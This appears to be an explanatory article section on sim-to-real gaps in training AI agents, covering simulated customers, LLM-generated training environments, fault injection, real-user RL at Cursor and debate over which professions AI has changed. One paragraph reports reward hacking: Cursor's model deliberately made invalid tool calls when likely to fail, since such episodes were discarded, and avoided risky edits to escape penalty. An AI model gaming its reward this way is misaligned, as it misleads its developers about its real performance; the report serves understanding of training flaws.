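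Customers simulated by language models tended to give all the details at once and rarely complained. About 29% of messages from people were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) attributes this to the models' training to be good assistants, which makes them unusually cooperative customers.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made an agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so a developer can't correct the simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount. Changing the model that played the customer also changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

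The automatic score also had errors, and it checked only whether the database ended up in the expected state. People judged 33% of the conversations it passed to be failures or only partial successes, and 71% of those it failed to be successes. Some of this disagreement may come from known mistakes in the tasks, and the participants were acting as customers, so the results did not affect them. Even so, an agent trained on this score would often receive the wrong reward.

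### Training on simulated users, testing on people

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) measured how an unrealistic simulated user affects training. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant with RL, changing only the simulated user. One user was a language model told to play a person. Another was the same model after the researchers had fitted it to messages that real people sent to chatbots. Other language models scored each conversation.

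Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn. The simulated scores in the table are out of 100.

| Assistant | Score with role-played user | Score with fitted user | How often people preferred it to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained on role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained on fitted user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

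Training on the role-played user raised the simulated score by 20 points but made no detectable difference to people. A developer who looked only at the first column would have thought the two trained assistants were equally good. The second column gives reason to doubt that, which supports the earlier advice to test a policy in a simulator it wasn't trained in.

Using a larger model to role-play the user did not significantly improve results on a separate set of real requests. Using a larger model fitted to real users did help, probably because it imitated people more closely. But a user simulator that suits one task may not suit another. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' customer-service test, a model fitted to real users in much the same way resembled people less than several ordinary models did, apparently because it had trouble following the detailed instructions for its role.

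### Training inside a model's imagination

Chen, Zhao and colleagues replaced the whole environment with a language model. They trained it on recorded episodes to reason about the consequences of an agent's action and write a description of the next page. The model also determined whether the agent had finished the task, and it generated new versions of tasks that the agent was already passing about half the time.

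They compared this with ordinary RL in three test environments: a shopping site, a simulated household and a set of realistic websites. The table shows success rates averaged across three agent models and two RL methods.

| Training | Steps in the original environment | Shopping | Household | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL in the original environment | 80,000 | 64.2% | 69.5% | 6.4% |
| RL in the generated environment | 0 | 62.5% | 63.9% | 11.8% |
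| Generated first, then original | 5,000 | 70.2% | 70.9% | 12.2% |

The count of zero steps in the original environments excludes the recorded steps used to fit the simulator. Agents trained in the simulator scored close to those trained in the original environment on the shopping tasks and about 6 points lower on the household tasks. They did better on the website tasks, but still failed almost nine times in ten. The simulator was most useful as preparation, because agents trained there first needed only 5,000 steps in the original environments to match or beat agents trained from scratch for 80,000 steps. All three original environments are benchmarks, so the experiment doesn't show how the agents would do on live websites with real customers.

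### Adding faults, or learning from real users

Domain randomization carries over to agents fairly directly. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues trained a small model on tasks with typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions. The drop in accuracy caused by misleading tool information shrank from 45 points to 33, and accuracy on clean tasks did not fall. The drop caused by error messages also shrank, from 31.5 points to 23.1, although the training included no error messages. Most of the drop remained in both cases. The model trained this way was more likely to try again after an error instead of giving up.

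Some companies can train on real users. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, releases a new version of its model as often as every five hours and turns users' reactions into rewards. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report small gains in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

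A model trained on real users can still exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor at first discarded episodes with invalid tool calls, so its model learned to make a broken call whenever it was likely to fail at a task. The model also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed and changed the rewards. Training on real users suits a product with a huge number of users who respond within an hour and can reject a bad edit, conditions that few airlines or law firms meet.

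### Does the gap explain which jobs AI has changed?

Lee argued in November 2026 that sim-to-real gaps help explain why AI has transformed programming and mathematics but not most other professions. Go is the extreme case, because DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself under the same rules it later faced against people. Programming languages also have exact rules, so code that runs in training will generally run elsewhere. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can verify a proof during training, and a proof it accepts is likely to satisfy mathematicians too. But lawyers and salespeople spend much of their time dealing with other people, whom nobody can simulate well. Lee therefore doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in such professions in 2027 or 2028.

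SemiAnalysis gives a simpler reason: RL on language models has worked best where a program can check the answer. This overlaps with Lee's argument, because a bad check is a gap in the reward. But some tasks are easy to simulate and hard to check, or the reverse. Writing an essay needs only a text editor, which is easy to copy, yet no program can reliably grade the essay. A sale has a clear outcome, so agents should learn selling quickly if checking is all that matters, but a simulated buyer may not behave like a real one.

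Suh and colleagues' experiment supports Lee on this point. The judges and scoring rules were the same for every assistant, so the difference people noticed must have come from the simulated user. The choice of simulated user made no significant difference on mathematics and coding questions, as Lee would expect. That result is weaker evidence, because training with either user hardly improved the assistants' calculations or code.

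Another possibility is that AI companies started with mathematics and code. Barber and Denain report that environments for office work are now a major area of growth, so the other professions may catch up as companies spend more. But the cost of an environment is hard to separate from the difficulty of simulating the work, because a mathematics task needs little more than a question and an answer, while a simulated office needs software, records and colleagues.

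Some agent failures at work have little to do with simulation. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes an AI-run shop in Anthropic's office that gave customers an invented payment address and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. Training with better simulated customers might not have prevented either mistake. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* points out that a single weak skill can hold back a whole kind of work, as poor image generation did with making presentations until image models improved.

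Lee's argument also explains models' capabilities better than their effect on the economy. *AI's Reliability Gap* puts most weight on the slow, uncertain work of reorganizing businesses around a new technology. Programming is the best test, because the simulators are good and the models are highly capable. Lee acknowledges that the mass unemployment many people expected has not arrived even there.
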